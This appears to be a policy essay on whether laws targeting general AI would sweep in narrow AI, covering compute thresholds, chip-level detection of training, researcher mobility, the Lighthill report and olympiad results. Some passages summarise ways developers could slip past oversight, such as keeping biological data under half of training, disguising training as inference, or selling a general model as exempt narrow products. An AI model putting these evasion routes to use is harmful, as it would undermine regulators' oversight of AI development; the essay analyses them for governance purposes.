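Frontier models have probably grown a good deal since Grok-3. Epoch found that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing 4.6-fold a year. If that continued, the largest runs of autumn 2026 would use more than ten times as much as those of early 2025. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a more recent survey of 1,196 models, found that the largest biology runs were still about 100 times smaller than frontier runs. Only a small share of the developers in that survey reported enough to estimate compute, so someone may have trained a larger biology model without reporting it.

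A threshold between $10^{25}$ and $10^{26}$ FLOP would therefore have exempted every narrow system in the table and covered Grok-3. This is strong evidence against the collateral claim when the law targets only the largest general models.

It is weaker evidence that compute can separate narrow AI from general AI as such. Epoch notes that xTrimoPGLM-100B is at roughly the same scale as GPT-3, a language model from 2020. GPT-3 could translate, summarise and answer questions, while xTrimoPGLM-100B works only on proteins. Similarly, a general model with 30 billion parameters, trained on the same 15 trillion tokens as the model in the worked example, would need $2.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, about as much as a large protein model. Compute measures how much training a model received, but whether that training covered one subject or many depends only on the data.

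### The European and American thresholds

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. In October 2023, an executive order by President Biden required developers to report to the US government on any model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations.

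The specialised model's training compute in the worked example is below the European threshold by a factor of more than 500. The general model's is 3.6 times the European threshold but only 36 per cent of the American one, so the order's general rule would not have covered that model. Changing the multiplier from 6 to anything between 5 and 8 would not move either model across a threshold.

The thresholds also differ in which models they cover. The European one applies only to models that already meet the legal definition of general-purpose AI, for which the European Commission has a separate guideline of $10^{23}$ FLOP. Passing $10^{25}$ FLOP would not by itself bring a protein model under the European rule. The American threshold applied to any model, so the developer of a large enough weather model would have had to report it.

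*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) found that the European threshold probably covered several existing models, while the American one probably covered none. In January 2025, the month before Grok-3 came out, President Trump revoked the executive order that set the American threshold.

The order also set a threshold of $10^{23}$ operations for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", such as DNA or protein sequences. This was a thousand times lower than the general threshold because officials were worried that such models could help someone design a biological weapon. The government was deliberately regulating narrow AI more tightly than general AI. The 3-billion-parameter model in the example would have been under the limit even if it had been trained only on proteins, since its training takes $1.8 \times 10^{22}$ operations. Training xTrimoPGLM-100B took six times the limit,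 and training ESM3 took more than ten times.

The word "primarily" left a gap. Epoch points out that Galactica-120B, a language model from 2022, was trained with more than $10^{23}$ operations, mostly on text but partly on protein and gene databases. It probably didn't have to meet the stricter rule. A model trained with $10^{25}$ FLOP typically uses around 10 trillion tokens, and Epoch suggests that a developer could include all of the roughly 7 billion known protein sequences while keeping biological data below half of the total. Such a model might do as well at biology as a smaller specialised one that had to report.

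Compute may also be a poor guide to danger in biology. *Training Compute Thresholds* notes that tools such as AlphaFold 2 usually need about 100 times less compute than general models, so a threshold low enough to catch them would also cover many developers. Data quality matters much more for these tools, and researchers have not established that their abilities grow predictably with compute. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) had already called compute controls impractical for many of them for the same reason. Compute thresholds are better suited to large general models, so a government worried about a dangerous narrow tool will probably need a different rule.

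### Efficiency and the shrinking gap

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Subramanian and colleagues matched GraphCast with roughly a seventeenth of its training compute, using a simple transformer instead of a more specialised design. For general models, *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

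That range is wide enough to support very different policies. Suppose a regulator wants the European threshold to keep covering models as capable as those $10^{25}$ FLOP initially produced. If efficiency improves 3-fold a year, the threshold has to fall to $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP after two years, which is close to ESM3's training compute. If it improves 60-fold a year, the threshold has to fall to about $2.8 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, well below the training compute of the specialised model in the worked example. A threshold based on compute alone would then cover much of the narrow AI it was meant to leave unregulated.

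Developers of narrow AI also benefit from efficiency gains, so they could train the same models with less compute and stay below a falling threshold. But they may prefer to use the compute they save to train bigger models. Narrow and general systems also may not improve at the same pace.

A lower threshold also covers many more developers. Epoch counted at least 324 models that had probably passed $10^{23}$ FLOP by May 2025. Even if the threshold stayed at $10^{26}$ FLOP, Epoch projected that the number of notable models above it would grow from about 10 in 2026 to more than 200 by 2030. Regulators could raise the threshold to keep the number manageable, but this would exempt models that they once thought worth watching.

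*Training Compute Thresholds* treats the rate of efficiency gains as an upper limit on how quickly a threshold needs to fall, because society may get better at defending itself against models of a given capability, and regulators may find that some of those models are less dangerous than they feared. It also objects to the AI Act letting the Commission amend the threshold in response to "increased hardware efficiency". Cheaper or faster chips let more people reach $10^{25}$ FLOP, but they don't make a model trained with that much compute any more capable.

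If efficiency improves for long enough, counting operations stops working. *The Closing Window* describes the extreme case where a single consumer graphics card can train a catastrophically dangerous model, and no inspector could monitor every gaming computer. *Small models, big threats* (2026) warns that abilities once confined to large systems are already spreading to models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, many of which run on cheap hardware. But running a model takes far less compute than training it, so this does not yet show that anyone can train a frontier model at home.

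### Specialised models that keep growing

Narrow models could also reach the threshold as their training compute grows. Epoch AI found that the compute used for biological sequence models grew 8-fold to 10-fold a year over the six years to early 2024. At that rate, a successor to a model the size of ESM3 would have reached the European threshold in about a year. Epoch later looked only at the largest models and found that growth had slowed. Compute for the leading protein language models, such as those in the ESM series, had grown about 3.7-fold a year since about 2021. Compute for more specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which use about a tenth as much, had grown about 2.2-fold a year since 2022. Both of these later estimates are uncertain because each rests on fewer than twenty models.

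ESM3 came out in June 2024, so growth of 3.7-fold a year would have taken the largest protein model to almost $10^{25}$ FLOP by early 2026. The highest reported figure in Epoch's survey, which includes general models released in February 2026, was still around $10^{24}$. Epoch thinks progress in biology depends more on the quantity and quality of data than on compute.

Weather forecasting shows more clearly why data might hold a narrow model back. Subramanian and colleagues trained models with budgets from $6 \times 10^{16}$ to $6 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP and found that error fell predictably as the budget grew. Two further models, trained with $3 \times 10^{20}$ and $2.25 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, did worse than the trend predicted. The archive they used has only about 350,000 hourly snapshots of the atmosphere, and the largest model had to go through its training data about 14 times. It seems to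 have begun memorising the data, and standard remedies for this didn't restore the trend.

A text model can learn from almost anything people have written, while a weather model has only Earth's weather records. This shortage of data would tend to keep narrow systems small even if their developers had unlimited chips. But finer measurements or artificial data could supply more to learn from, and Subramanian and colleagues note that some weather models already approach 100 billion parameters. A law could exempt a narrow model that crossed a compute threshold, but only if someone could show that the model was narrow.

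### Compute spent after training

Thresholds based on training compute leave out the compute used to run the finished model. The same language model can produce better answers if it uses extra compute to write out a long chain of reasoning first, or to try a problem many times and choose the best attempt. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that neither the European nor the American threshold counted this compute. Developers can also stay below a threshold in other ways while keeping much of the capability it was meant to catch.

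How much this matters is disputed. *Training Compute Thresholds*, which appeared before reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, predicted that improvements after pretraining would rarely let a model match one pretrained with ten or a hundred times more compute. Ansari argues that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier, and would keep thresholds only as a first screen. Even so, the extra compute does not give a model new subjects to work on. Some capable general models may escape a threshold, but that does not support the claim that thresholds must catch narrow AI.

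Companies also report their own training compute. Ansari notes in the hardware paper that neither the European Union nor the United States had an independent technical way to check the figures. An inspector would need information from the chips themselves to do so.

### What an inspector can learn from the chips

The scale of a computing job is the easiest thing to see. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) compared clusters used for language models with older clusters used for mixed deep-learning work. Jobs on 256 or more GPUs used over 96 per cent of the computing time in one language-model cluster, while single-GPU jobs used over 68 per cent in one of the older clusters. A cloud company could therefore ignore most of its customers and look closely at the few with very large jobs, as *Governing Through the Cloud* recommends.

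It is harder to tell what a large job is for. Ansari says electricity use alone isn't enough to distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. In 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* still listed as an open question whether anyone could reliably sort jobs into training, inference (running a finished model) and work unrelated to AI.

Researchers have since made a lot of progress on that question. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the electric current in a GPU's power supply ten million times a second. They recorded 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI, in 930 samples of five seconds each. Their classifier put 97 per cent of the samples in the right category, including for models it had not been trained on. The optimiser's parameter updates were especially easy to recognise. They also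 tested four ways of disguising training as inference. For three of them, a hardened version of the classifier detected at least 99 per cent of the training without having been trained on that disguise.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) reached a similar result using routine readings from the chip. Its data covered 93 training jobs, 59 of them disguised, as well as 40 inference jobs and 19 jobs unrelated to AI. These tests cover only a small part of the variety of work in a commercial data centre, and a determined government would have more time to develop a disguise than the researchers did. Still, they suggest that an inspector could often tell when someone was training a model.

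But neither study tried to tell narrow training from general training. The AI models in Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings were all language models, so their results can't show whether a protein model would look different. It might not, because a protein language model and a text model of the same size can use the same architecture and optimiser, in which case nearly all of their arithmetic is the same. An unusual design such as AlphaFold's might leave a recognisable pattern, though its developers could change the design in the next version.

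An inspector would probably have to examine the training data or test the finished model to find out whether a large run was producing a chatbot or a protein model. Both are feasible when there are only a few very large runs to check. A drug company might reasonably object to showing an inspector its unpublished research, and requiring such inspections of every laboratory with a few dozen chips would be expensive and intrusive.

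## Shared researchers and funding

Training a model requires skilled people as well as chips, and people can change jobs more easily than a company can move a data centre. The objection to targeted regulation rests on the assumptions that engineers who build narrow systems could also build general ones, and that income from narrow products funds general research.

### Which skills carry over

An engineer training a weather model on 32 chips works on much the same problems as one training a small language model. She has to divide the work among the chips and keep them from sitting idle while they wait for one another. When the error stops falling, she has to find out whether the fault is in the data, the code or a setting.

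Testing skills also carry over between narrow and general AI. If the makers of the hospital's fracture program train it on one X-ray of a patient and test it on another X-ray of the same patient, the program will look better than it is. Developers of language models have a similar problem when test questions appear in the web pages the model learned from.

Other knowledge does not transfer between narrow and general AI. AlphaFold's developers had to understand how a protein chain can bend and how far to trust an experimental structure, which is little help in building a chatbot. Staff at a frontier laboratory know how to keep tens of thousands of chips working together for months while some of them break down, and how to train a model on people's judgements of its replies, neither of which our weather engineer has probably ever had to do.

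She could learn both from colleagues if a frontier laboratory hired her. A dozen weather engineers starting on their own would have to work out a great deal and would need far more chips. So narrow AI supplies good recruits to existing laboratories, but a narrow AI team is some way from being a frontier laboratory. After a ban, the people best able to build a general model in secret would be those who had built one legally, and many of them would presumably have taken jobs in narrow AI.

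### People who moved

Several well-known researchers have moved from working on narrow systems to working on general ones. Dario Amodei worked on speech recognition at the Chinese company Baidu before he led work on large language models at OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. Jakub Pachocki helped lead OpenAI's project to play the video game Dota 2, and later led the development of GPT-4. Noam Brown built programs that beat professional poker players, then joined OpenAI to work on reasoning models. Julian Schrittwieser, one of the developers of AlphaZero, moved to Anthropic. Researchers also move in the other direction. Liam Fedus left a senior post at OpenAI to co-found Periodic Labs, which applies AI to materials science.

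These cases show that researchers can move from narrow to general AI, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens because they all involve famous people. A better test would count how many of the people who trained narrow systems in a given year were working on general models five years later. The game-playing teams are also unusual because DeepMind and OpenAI set out to build general AI and chose games as practice, so we would expect their staff to go on to general models. The staff of a company that sells fracture-detection software may be much less likely to do so.

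### The Lighthill report

Britain once tried something like a targeted restriction on AI research, by withdrawing support rather than banning it. In the early 1970s the Science Research Council, which funded university science, was getting more and more applications for AI research. It asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician who did not work on AI, to review the field. He spent about two months reading and talking to researchers, and the council published his report in 1973.

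Lighthill's *Artificial Intelligence* (1972) sorted research into three categories by its long-term purpose. Category A, advanced automation, aimed to replace people in specific jobs, such as reading print, translating documents or assembling products. Category C used computers to build and test theories of the central nervous system. Category B, which Lighthill called "building robots", was a bridge between the two. It covered machines and programs that imitated human abilities, such as coordinating hand and eye or solving everyday problems, without doing a useful job. He counted chess programs as robots too.

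He thought automation and brain research had made respectable progress, though less than people had hoped. He thought the bridge category had failed and that a general-purpose problem-solving program was "as remote as ever". He blamed what he called the combinatorial explosion. A program that knows 10 facts can pair them in 45 ways, but one that knows 1,000 can pair them in 499,500 ways, and there are far more chains of several facts. A program that tried to reason by searching through these combinations soon ran out of time, and faster computers barely helped.

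The programs that did work avoided this search because people had built detailed knowledge of one subject into them. Lighthill's best example was DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of a chemical from laboratory measurements. Much of the expertise needed to build it was in chemistry, which would not have helped anyone build a general system. A modern neural network gets most of its knowledge from data, so its engineers' skills are easier to use elsewhere. Narrow and general AI therefore probably shared less expertise in 1972 than they do today.

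Lighthill's report made no costed recommendations, though it is often remembered as a recommendation to cut robotics, and the published version left out his comments on particular British projects. He forecast that over the next 25 years automation would draw closer to engineering, and brain modelling to psychology and neurobiology, while the bridge category lost prestige and then money. He was not a wholly independent judge. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that the council had given him a preliminary steer, and that he believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems.

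### What Britain cut and what survived

The report's effects went well beyond the bridge category. *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (Howe, 2007) describes a decade-long "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics. According to the usual account, the government stopped supporting AI research at most British universities. Yet Lighthill had been fairly kind to much of the field. He credited automation work with real achievements and thought computer models had helped psychology. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) draws the same contrast in its summary of the report.

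*Lighthill 17 years on* (Lam, 1990) suggests how the Lighthill report influenced funding decisions. Lam, a former civil servant, had served on a government research board and a jury at the same time. In both, he saw well-meaning people with no firm opinion wait for someone to express a strong one and then gather round it. He thought the report supplied that strong opinion, especially for the great majority who had not read it. They knew only that it was unfavourable to AI, and this was enough to tip a doubtful decision. Lam adds that AI as a single field remained out of favour during the 1970s.

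This is evidence for the collateral claim, but automation and robotics suffered together because people called both of them AI, not because they shared methods or equipment. Even a clearly drafted modern ban could do similar damage if investors or hospital managers who hadn't read the law heard that the government had banned "dangerous AI" and became nervous about a fracture detector.

Edinburgh had the country's most prominent AI group. In 1974 a university committee recommended that Edinburgh keep AI research but merge its rival groups into one department. Donald Michie, who had founded the group and was mainly interested in intelligent robots, got a separate unit. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who wanted to use computers to understand the mind, left for Sussex. Lighthill's argument was only part of the reason for these changes. Howe, who led the merged department for almost two decades,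 says that the senior staff had been quarrelling for years and that news of this had prompted the council to commission Lighthill's review.

The new department worked mostly on automated reasoning, models of thought, children's learning and the theory of computation. Much of this was the kind of research Lighthill had favoured. In a 1982 letter quoted by Agar, Lighthill defended his own record, claiming that the changes after his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish". In the same year, two other scientists who reviewed British AI for the council recommended a significant upgrade of Edinburgh's staff and facilities, which suggests that AI there was not flourishing in every respect. One of the two had backed Lighthill's conclusions in 1973.

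Work on robots and language came back within about ten years. In Edinburgh, David Warren had developed a version of the programming language Prolog, which Howe says strongly influenced Japan's Fifth Generation project, a national programme to build a new kind of computer. According to Alliance Manchester Business School's *Creating an innovation ecosystem for AI*, Japan's plans alarmed the British government, which responded in 1983 with the Alvey Programme, a £350 million scheme for joint research by companies and universities. With money from the programme and related schemes, Edinburgh's department grew from 4 academic staff to 15. Two of its four main areas were now intelligent robotics and natural language processing, the kinds of basic research that Howe says the report had criticised most.

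Lam gives most of the credit for the revival to the Japanese project, while Howe emphasises the commercial success of expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in a narrow subject. In both accounts, people who had continued doing permitted work were ready when funders changed their minds. Banning general AI while sparing narrow AI would probably preserve expertise in the same way. That expertise would be a danger if a later government repealed the ban or some researchers ignored it. But it would also make a mistaken ban less harmful, since a country could restart the work without training a new generation of researchers.

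### Where the categories failed

Lighthill's categories would have been hard to use as a legal line, because some research could be placed in more than one. In 1973, Edinburgh's robot Freddy II could assemble objects from a heap of parts. Its builders were interested in intelligent robots, so it looks like bridge research, but Lighthill thought factory assembly was one of the most promising areas of automation. Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a program that held typed conversations about coloured blocks on an imaginary table. It was also hard to classify, because robot builders considered it a success for the bridge category, while Lighthill agreed that it was a robot but thought it contributed mainly to the psychology of language.

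Researchers also disputed the whole scheme. Agar quotes John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who wrote that if one took the categories seriously, "most AI researchers lose intellectual contact with Lighthill immediately". But Michie, who attacked the report, had divided the field in a very similar way in the 1960s, with automation at one end, brain research at the other and a bridge between them. He disagreed with Lighthill about whether the bridge was worth funding.

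A bigger problem was that the categories were a poor guide to where general AI would come from. Lighthill put neural networks under brain research and machine translation under automation, so a government that followed his scheme exactly would have spared both. Geoffrey Hinton, whose later work on neural networks helped make today's language models possible, was a doctoral student of Longuet-Higgins in the 1970s. By 1990, according to Lam, computer scientists had taken over neural networks from psychologists and were selling them for fairly narrow uses such as recognising patterns. The transformer came out of translation research much later.

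A regulator who wants to stop general AI by closing certain lines of research may choose the wrong ones, as Lighthill would have in 1972, despite being an expert observer with access to the leading researchers. This is not a criticism of his advice to the council, because he was not trying to prevent general AI, which he did not expect in the twentieth century. The case is less relevant to a law aimed at finished models, because Britain had no general model to restrict.

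### The Mansfield Amendment

The United States tried a test based on purpose at about the same time. In late 1969 Congress passed a defence authorisation act. Its section 203, known as the Mansfield Amendment, barred the military from paying for research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". Physics Today printed the wording and reported that some university researchers feared that if they described their work as militarily relevant, they might have to justify to militant students accepting military money for work that used to count as "pure". Others welcomed the prospect of less military influence on universities.

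Their worry points to a weakness in any rule based on stated purpose. A laboratory that wanted to study how a computer could understand English sentences could have truthfully told the Pentagon that officers would one day be able to question a supply database by typing to it. The research need not have changed. GAO's *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, prepared by Congress's auditors at Mansfield's request, reviewed how the Pentagon was applying the rule.

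Congress loosened the wording a year later to require only a potential relationship to a military function, but the pressure for practical results continued. During the 1970s the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, which had funded much of American AI research with few conditions, increasingly asked for projects with stated military uses. Some open-ended work lost its funding, while researchers found applications for other projects.

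The amendment, section 203, applied to all defence research, from physics to psychology, so it did not separate narrow AI from general AI. A modern law that exempted research "for medical purposes" would have the same problem, because a company could honestly describe a general model as a tool for doctors. The exemption would be harder to abuse if it also depended on what the model could do.

### Who pays for frontier research

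Both governments had influence because public bodies paid for most of the AI research in their universities. Cutting a grant today would have little effect on a frontier laboratory, since companies now provide most of the money.

Some of the money for developing general AI comes from narrow AI. When someone opens a social media page, a program predicts how likely they are to click on each of thousands of advertisements, and the company shows the ones that should earn the most. Google and Meta make most of their income from advertising and use part of it to develop general models. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and funded it for years while it had few products to sell. Microsoft invested in OpenAI with profits from software and cloud computing, which are mostly not AI.

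The spillover claim is plausible here, but the size of the effect depends on the company's managers. A company might earn $200 billion a year from advertising and spend $40 billion on general AI. If a new rule on targeted advertising reduced its advertising income by 5 per cent, or $10 billion, and it cut all its spending in proportion, general AI would lose $2 billion. Managers who see general AI as the future of the business might instead protect its whole budget and cut something else, or borrow. The general AI budget would fall by a quarter only if they took the full $10 billion from it.

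The link is weaker for OpenAI and Anthropic, which earn mainly by selling access to general models. A tax on fracture detectors or advertising software would hardly affect their sales. They have also raised a lot of money from investors, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so some income from older businesses still reaches them. But these investors expect general models to be profitable, and the two companies could raise money elsewhere if one investor stopped funding them. As general models earn more, spillover through funding should keep weakening.

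Funding could better support the claim that a ban on general AI would also harm narrow AI. Google paid for AlphaFold through DeepMind, a laboratory whose larger aim was general intelligence. If a ban ruled out that aim, Google might put more money into specialised science, or it might decide that protein research did not justify such a large laboratory. Sales to general AI developers also help pay for the design of faster chips, which weather forecasters use. A ban would probably lower chip prices at first, because data centres would lose their biggest customers, but slow the development of better chips later.

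A ban on general AI would benefit narrow AI by putting researchers on the job market. Hospitals and weather services struggle to match the salaries at frontier laboratories, and a ban would remove their richest competitors for staff. It is hard to predict how far this would make up for lost investment.

### When general models do the research

The argument from shared expertise assumes that people do the research, which is becoming less true at the frontier. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic (June 2026) reports that Claude, its general model, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February.

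Anthropic reports both figures about itself, and it used its own models to make the ratings behind the second. The share of code also overstates Claude's part in the research, because a person may have chosen the experiment, and a small change to a crucial file counts for less than a long routine program. People supervise even the work that Claude leads. Still, the direction of the figures is clear enough to affect the argument.

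If general models do more of the work, a frontier laboratory needs fewer recruits from narrow AI, so spillover through people weakens. But the risk of leakage grows. The dozen weather engineers who tried to build a general model on their own lacked experience of very large training runs. A capable general model could make up for some of that inexperience by finding faults in their code or suggesting how to recover from a failed run, though they would still need the chips and the data.

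Whether they could get this help after a ban depends on what the ban covered. If a law stopped companies from training new general models but let them keep selling existing ones, the help would remain available to everyone. If the law also shut down existing models, most people would lose access, but anyone who had already downloaded a capable model would not. This is one reason some proposals would limit the use of AI in AI research.

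Shutting down existing general models would also harm the makers of narrow AI in a new way. The hospital's fracture program contains no general model, but its makers may use one to write their training code and check their results. They could go back to working without it, as they did a few years ago, but they would need more programmers or more time.

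## Whether a strong narrow system can be built without a general one

Suppose a law bans general models, but the chips, engineers and money for narrow AI remain available. A hospital that used a language model to draft discharge letters would still need someone to build a narrow program that drafts them as well. If developers can only build such a program by training a general model first, an exemption for narrow AI would allow much less than it seems to.

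### Skills that depend on other skills

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) observe that the models that are best at mathematics and coding also contain knowledge of Roman history and home cooking. To study when a network needs broad training to learn a narrow skill, they designed an artificial task in which they controlled everything there was to learn.

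Each example is a string of 68 zeros and ones. The last 64 are data. The first four are switches, and each switch has its own hidden group of four data bits. When one switch is on, the network has to say whether that group contains an odd or an even number of ones. When all four are on, it has to answer for all 16 bits together:

$$y=\Big(\sum_{j\in I_1\cup I_2\cup I_3\cup I_4}x_j\Big)\bmod 2$$

Here $I_1$ to $I_4$ are the hidden groups, $x_j$ is the value of data bit $j$, and $y$ is 1 for odd and 0 for even.

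The network has to discover the groups from examples. There are about 635,000 ways to choose 4 bits out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. The network also can't find the 16 bits gradually, because an answer based on 15 of them is correct only half the time.

Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on the 16-bit problem alone, and after two billion examples none had learned it. When they mixed in the four easy problems in equal shares, 27 out of 40 networks learned the hard one, typically within 200 million examples. Their explanation is that the network's first layer works out whether each group is odd or even and the second layer combines the four answers, so the network never has to find all 16 bits from scratch. Networks with one such layer learned much more slowly, and only 19 out of 40 succeeded.

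Something similar may happen in language models, since R1-Zero's trial-and-error learning also depended on simpler abilities from pretraining. But Michaud and colleagues call their artificial task "fairly contrived" and don't know how strong the effect is in real tasks. They also point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a huge collection of text.

The breadth that helped was also limited, since the easy problems were the building blocks of the hard one. The experiment gives no reason to think that unrelated puzzles would have worked as well. A mathematics program might likewise need arithmetic and algebra but not recipes. But nobody has a list of the building blocks of a good discharge letter, so developers train on nearly everything and rely on the network to learn whichever parts are useful.

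### Cutting a narrow model out of a general one

A company could instead train a broad model and narrow it afterwards. Pruning deletes the parts of a network that matter least to the chosen task, and a little more training then restores lost performance. Distillation trains a new, smaller network to imitate the large one's outputs on that task.

Pruning would be easy if each skill had its own neurons, the small units that make up a network. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two separate families of their odd-or-even problems, then tried to remove the ability to solve one family. The two skills were often entangled. After they pruned as much as they could without losing the skill they wanted, a little retraining could often bring back part of the other. They got a cleaner result by first training the network with a penalty that pushes whole neurons towards zero. In the case they describe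 in detail, they then could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

They also compared the methods on two more realistic tasks. The first was to recognise only the even digits in a standard set of handwritten numbers, starting from a network with two layers of 1,200 neurons each. Pruning needed fewer examples than distillation or training from scratch to reach 97 per cent accuracy, and only pruning could reliably reach it with fewer than 25 neurons. The second task was to predict Python code. They pruned a Llama model from Meta with about a billion parameters, and for a given size and amount of data, the pruned model did better than new models trained from scratch or distilled from a larger Llama.

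Oddly, after retraining, a Llama model that had lost randomly chosen parts did about as well as one that had lost the parts apparently least relevant to Python. So the Python skill seems to be spread across the network. Michaud and colleagues did not test what else their pruned language models could still do, which they list as a limitation. The omission matters to regulators because a small model that is good at Python may also be able to write essays, or may quickly relearn how.

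Michaud and colleagues also leave open whether a general model is mostly a large collection of separate skills or gets its ability from a single method of reasoning that it applies to everything. If it is mostly a collection of skills, engineers should in principle be able to copy out the ones they want. If it relies on a single method, a narrow model as strong as a general one could be hard to make, because it would need the same method.

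Pruning and distillation both start with a general model. Under a ban on new general models, companies could keep making narrow tools from existing ones if the law let them keep those models. But the tools would gradually fall behind those that could have been made from newer general models.

### The mathematical olympiad, 2024 to 2026

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets school students six problems worth seven points each. In 2024 Google DeepMind tried two specialised systems on them. AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with a program that uses fixed rules to derive geometric facts. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step.

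Few people write mathematics in Lean, so DeepMind automated the translation of ordinary problems into it, and AlphaProof trained on about 80 million of them, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). For hard contest problems, it also trained on variants of each problem. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four problems, including the hardest, but took two to three days. They scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal.

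A year later, general language models from OpenAI and DeepMind each scored 35 by writing proofs in ordinary prose within the students' time limit. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OpenAI's entry as an experimental general-purpose reasoning model. Former medallists graded its proofs, while the IMO certified DeepMind's result. DeepMind had replaced its specialised systems with what its announcement called an "advanced version" of its general model, Gemini (Luong and Lockhart, 2025).

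The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that in 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores for their AI systems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where only 7 of the 666 students scored the full 42 points. An investor said that four other models also scored 42 when he gave them the problems. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) adds that AI agents graded those four models, while IMO graders marked the Huawei and Xiaohongshu entries.

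Specialised systems still attempt the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), but their developers now often start with a general model. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at NVIDIA trained two specialists from Nemotron 3 Ultra, a general model with 550 billion parameters. The team trained the first on about 415,000 examples of writing, checking and repairing proofs, and the second with reinforcement learning. All three models proposed proofs, and the two specialists checked them. The system scored 30, one point above the gold cutoff, with full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two.

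*AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes tests in which Claude Fable 5, a general model from Anthropic, solved all six problems. A second AI model checked the proofs and three former medallists reviewed its verdicts, so the score is not official. The two systems also differ in too many ways for a fair comparison, but the results suggest that using a better general model can help more than specialised training of a weaker one.

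Programming contests show the same pattern. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) reports that a language model with extra training for such contests scored 535.4 at the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics. The best human contestant scored 498.27.

Systems built around Lean still have one advantage, certainty, because a computer can check their proofs mechanically. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two of them, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates. The NVIDIA system had only language models to check its work, and their estimate of its score, about 32, included credit for flawed proofs on two problems.

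The two approaches can also be combined. In January 2026 the general model GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Aristotle, a specialised system from Harmonic, translated the proofs into Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* cautions that mathematicians consider these problems fairly easy and that some already had published solutions.

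The claim that a ban on general models would also remove the best mathematical systems has become stronger since 2024. A ban that year would have spared systems close to the best available, although AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 also used language models. The same ban today would remove most of the leading systems or the models their makers started from.

### Weather and proteins

Specialised systems still lead in weather forecasting and protein structure prediction. GraphCast can turn measurements of today's atmosphere into a forecast, which Nemotron 3 Ultra was not built to do, despite being about 15,000 times larger. A chatbot that tells someone whether it will rain on Tuesday has normally looked up a forecast that another program made. A general model can explain what a protein does, but a biologist who wants an accurate shape will run AlphaFold or a program like it.

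The difference probably lies in the data. Weather archives record what happened next across the globe, so a network that predicts the wind correctly but not the temperature gets credit for the wind and can improve gradually. A proof with one false step may be worthless, and a network that starts from random guesses would almost never produce a correct one. Olympiad problems are also written in words, whereas weather data is numerical. AlphaZero could learn chess starting from random play for a related reason, since even random players finish games and win some of them.

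Training on somewhat broader data helps in these fields as well, but the data still comes from within the subject. AlphaFold 3 learned from several kinds of molecule, and this didn't give it unrelated abilities such as writing prose.

This lead may not last, since specialised systems were also ahead in olympiad mathematics until 2025. A general model could also become useful to forecasters by learning to run GraphCast, without replacing it. For now, a ban on general AI would leave the best weather and protein tools in place. It would probably harm narrow AI most in fields where the work consists of language, code or reasoning in words.

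### General models sold as narrow products

Most domain-specific models are now general models with further training, as Michaud and colleagues note, although there are exceptions. A seller can make a general model behave like a narrow product in three main ways, and each leaves most of the original model in place.

The cheapest way to narrow a general model is with a prompt, like the customer-service chatbot's page of instructions. A seller can also fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller set of data. This changes the weights, but often not very deeply. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) opens by quoting an earlier study, which found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. A little more fine-tuning can bring those abilities back.

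The third way is a filter, a separate program that blocks unsuitable requests or answers. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model without the filter.

Suppose a law exempts any product sold for a single purpose. A company could train the most powerful general model in the world and sell it only as a tax assistant, a homework tutor and a letter-writing tool. Each product would be exempt, even though the law was meant to stop models like the one behind them. Basing the exemption on the underlying model would close this loophole, but it would also ban a hospital's letter-writing program if that program used a general model.

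One option is to apply the rules on general AI to the developer of the underlying model but not to the firm that wrote the hospital's instructions. If the rules ban general AI, the firm still couldn't offer its letter-writing program, because it would have no legal model to rent. This approach works better for requirements such as testing or reporting, which a developer can meet once for all the products built on its model.

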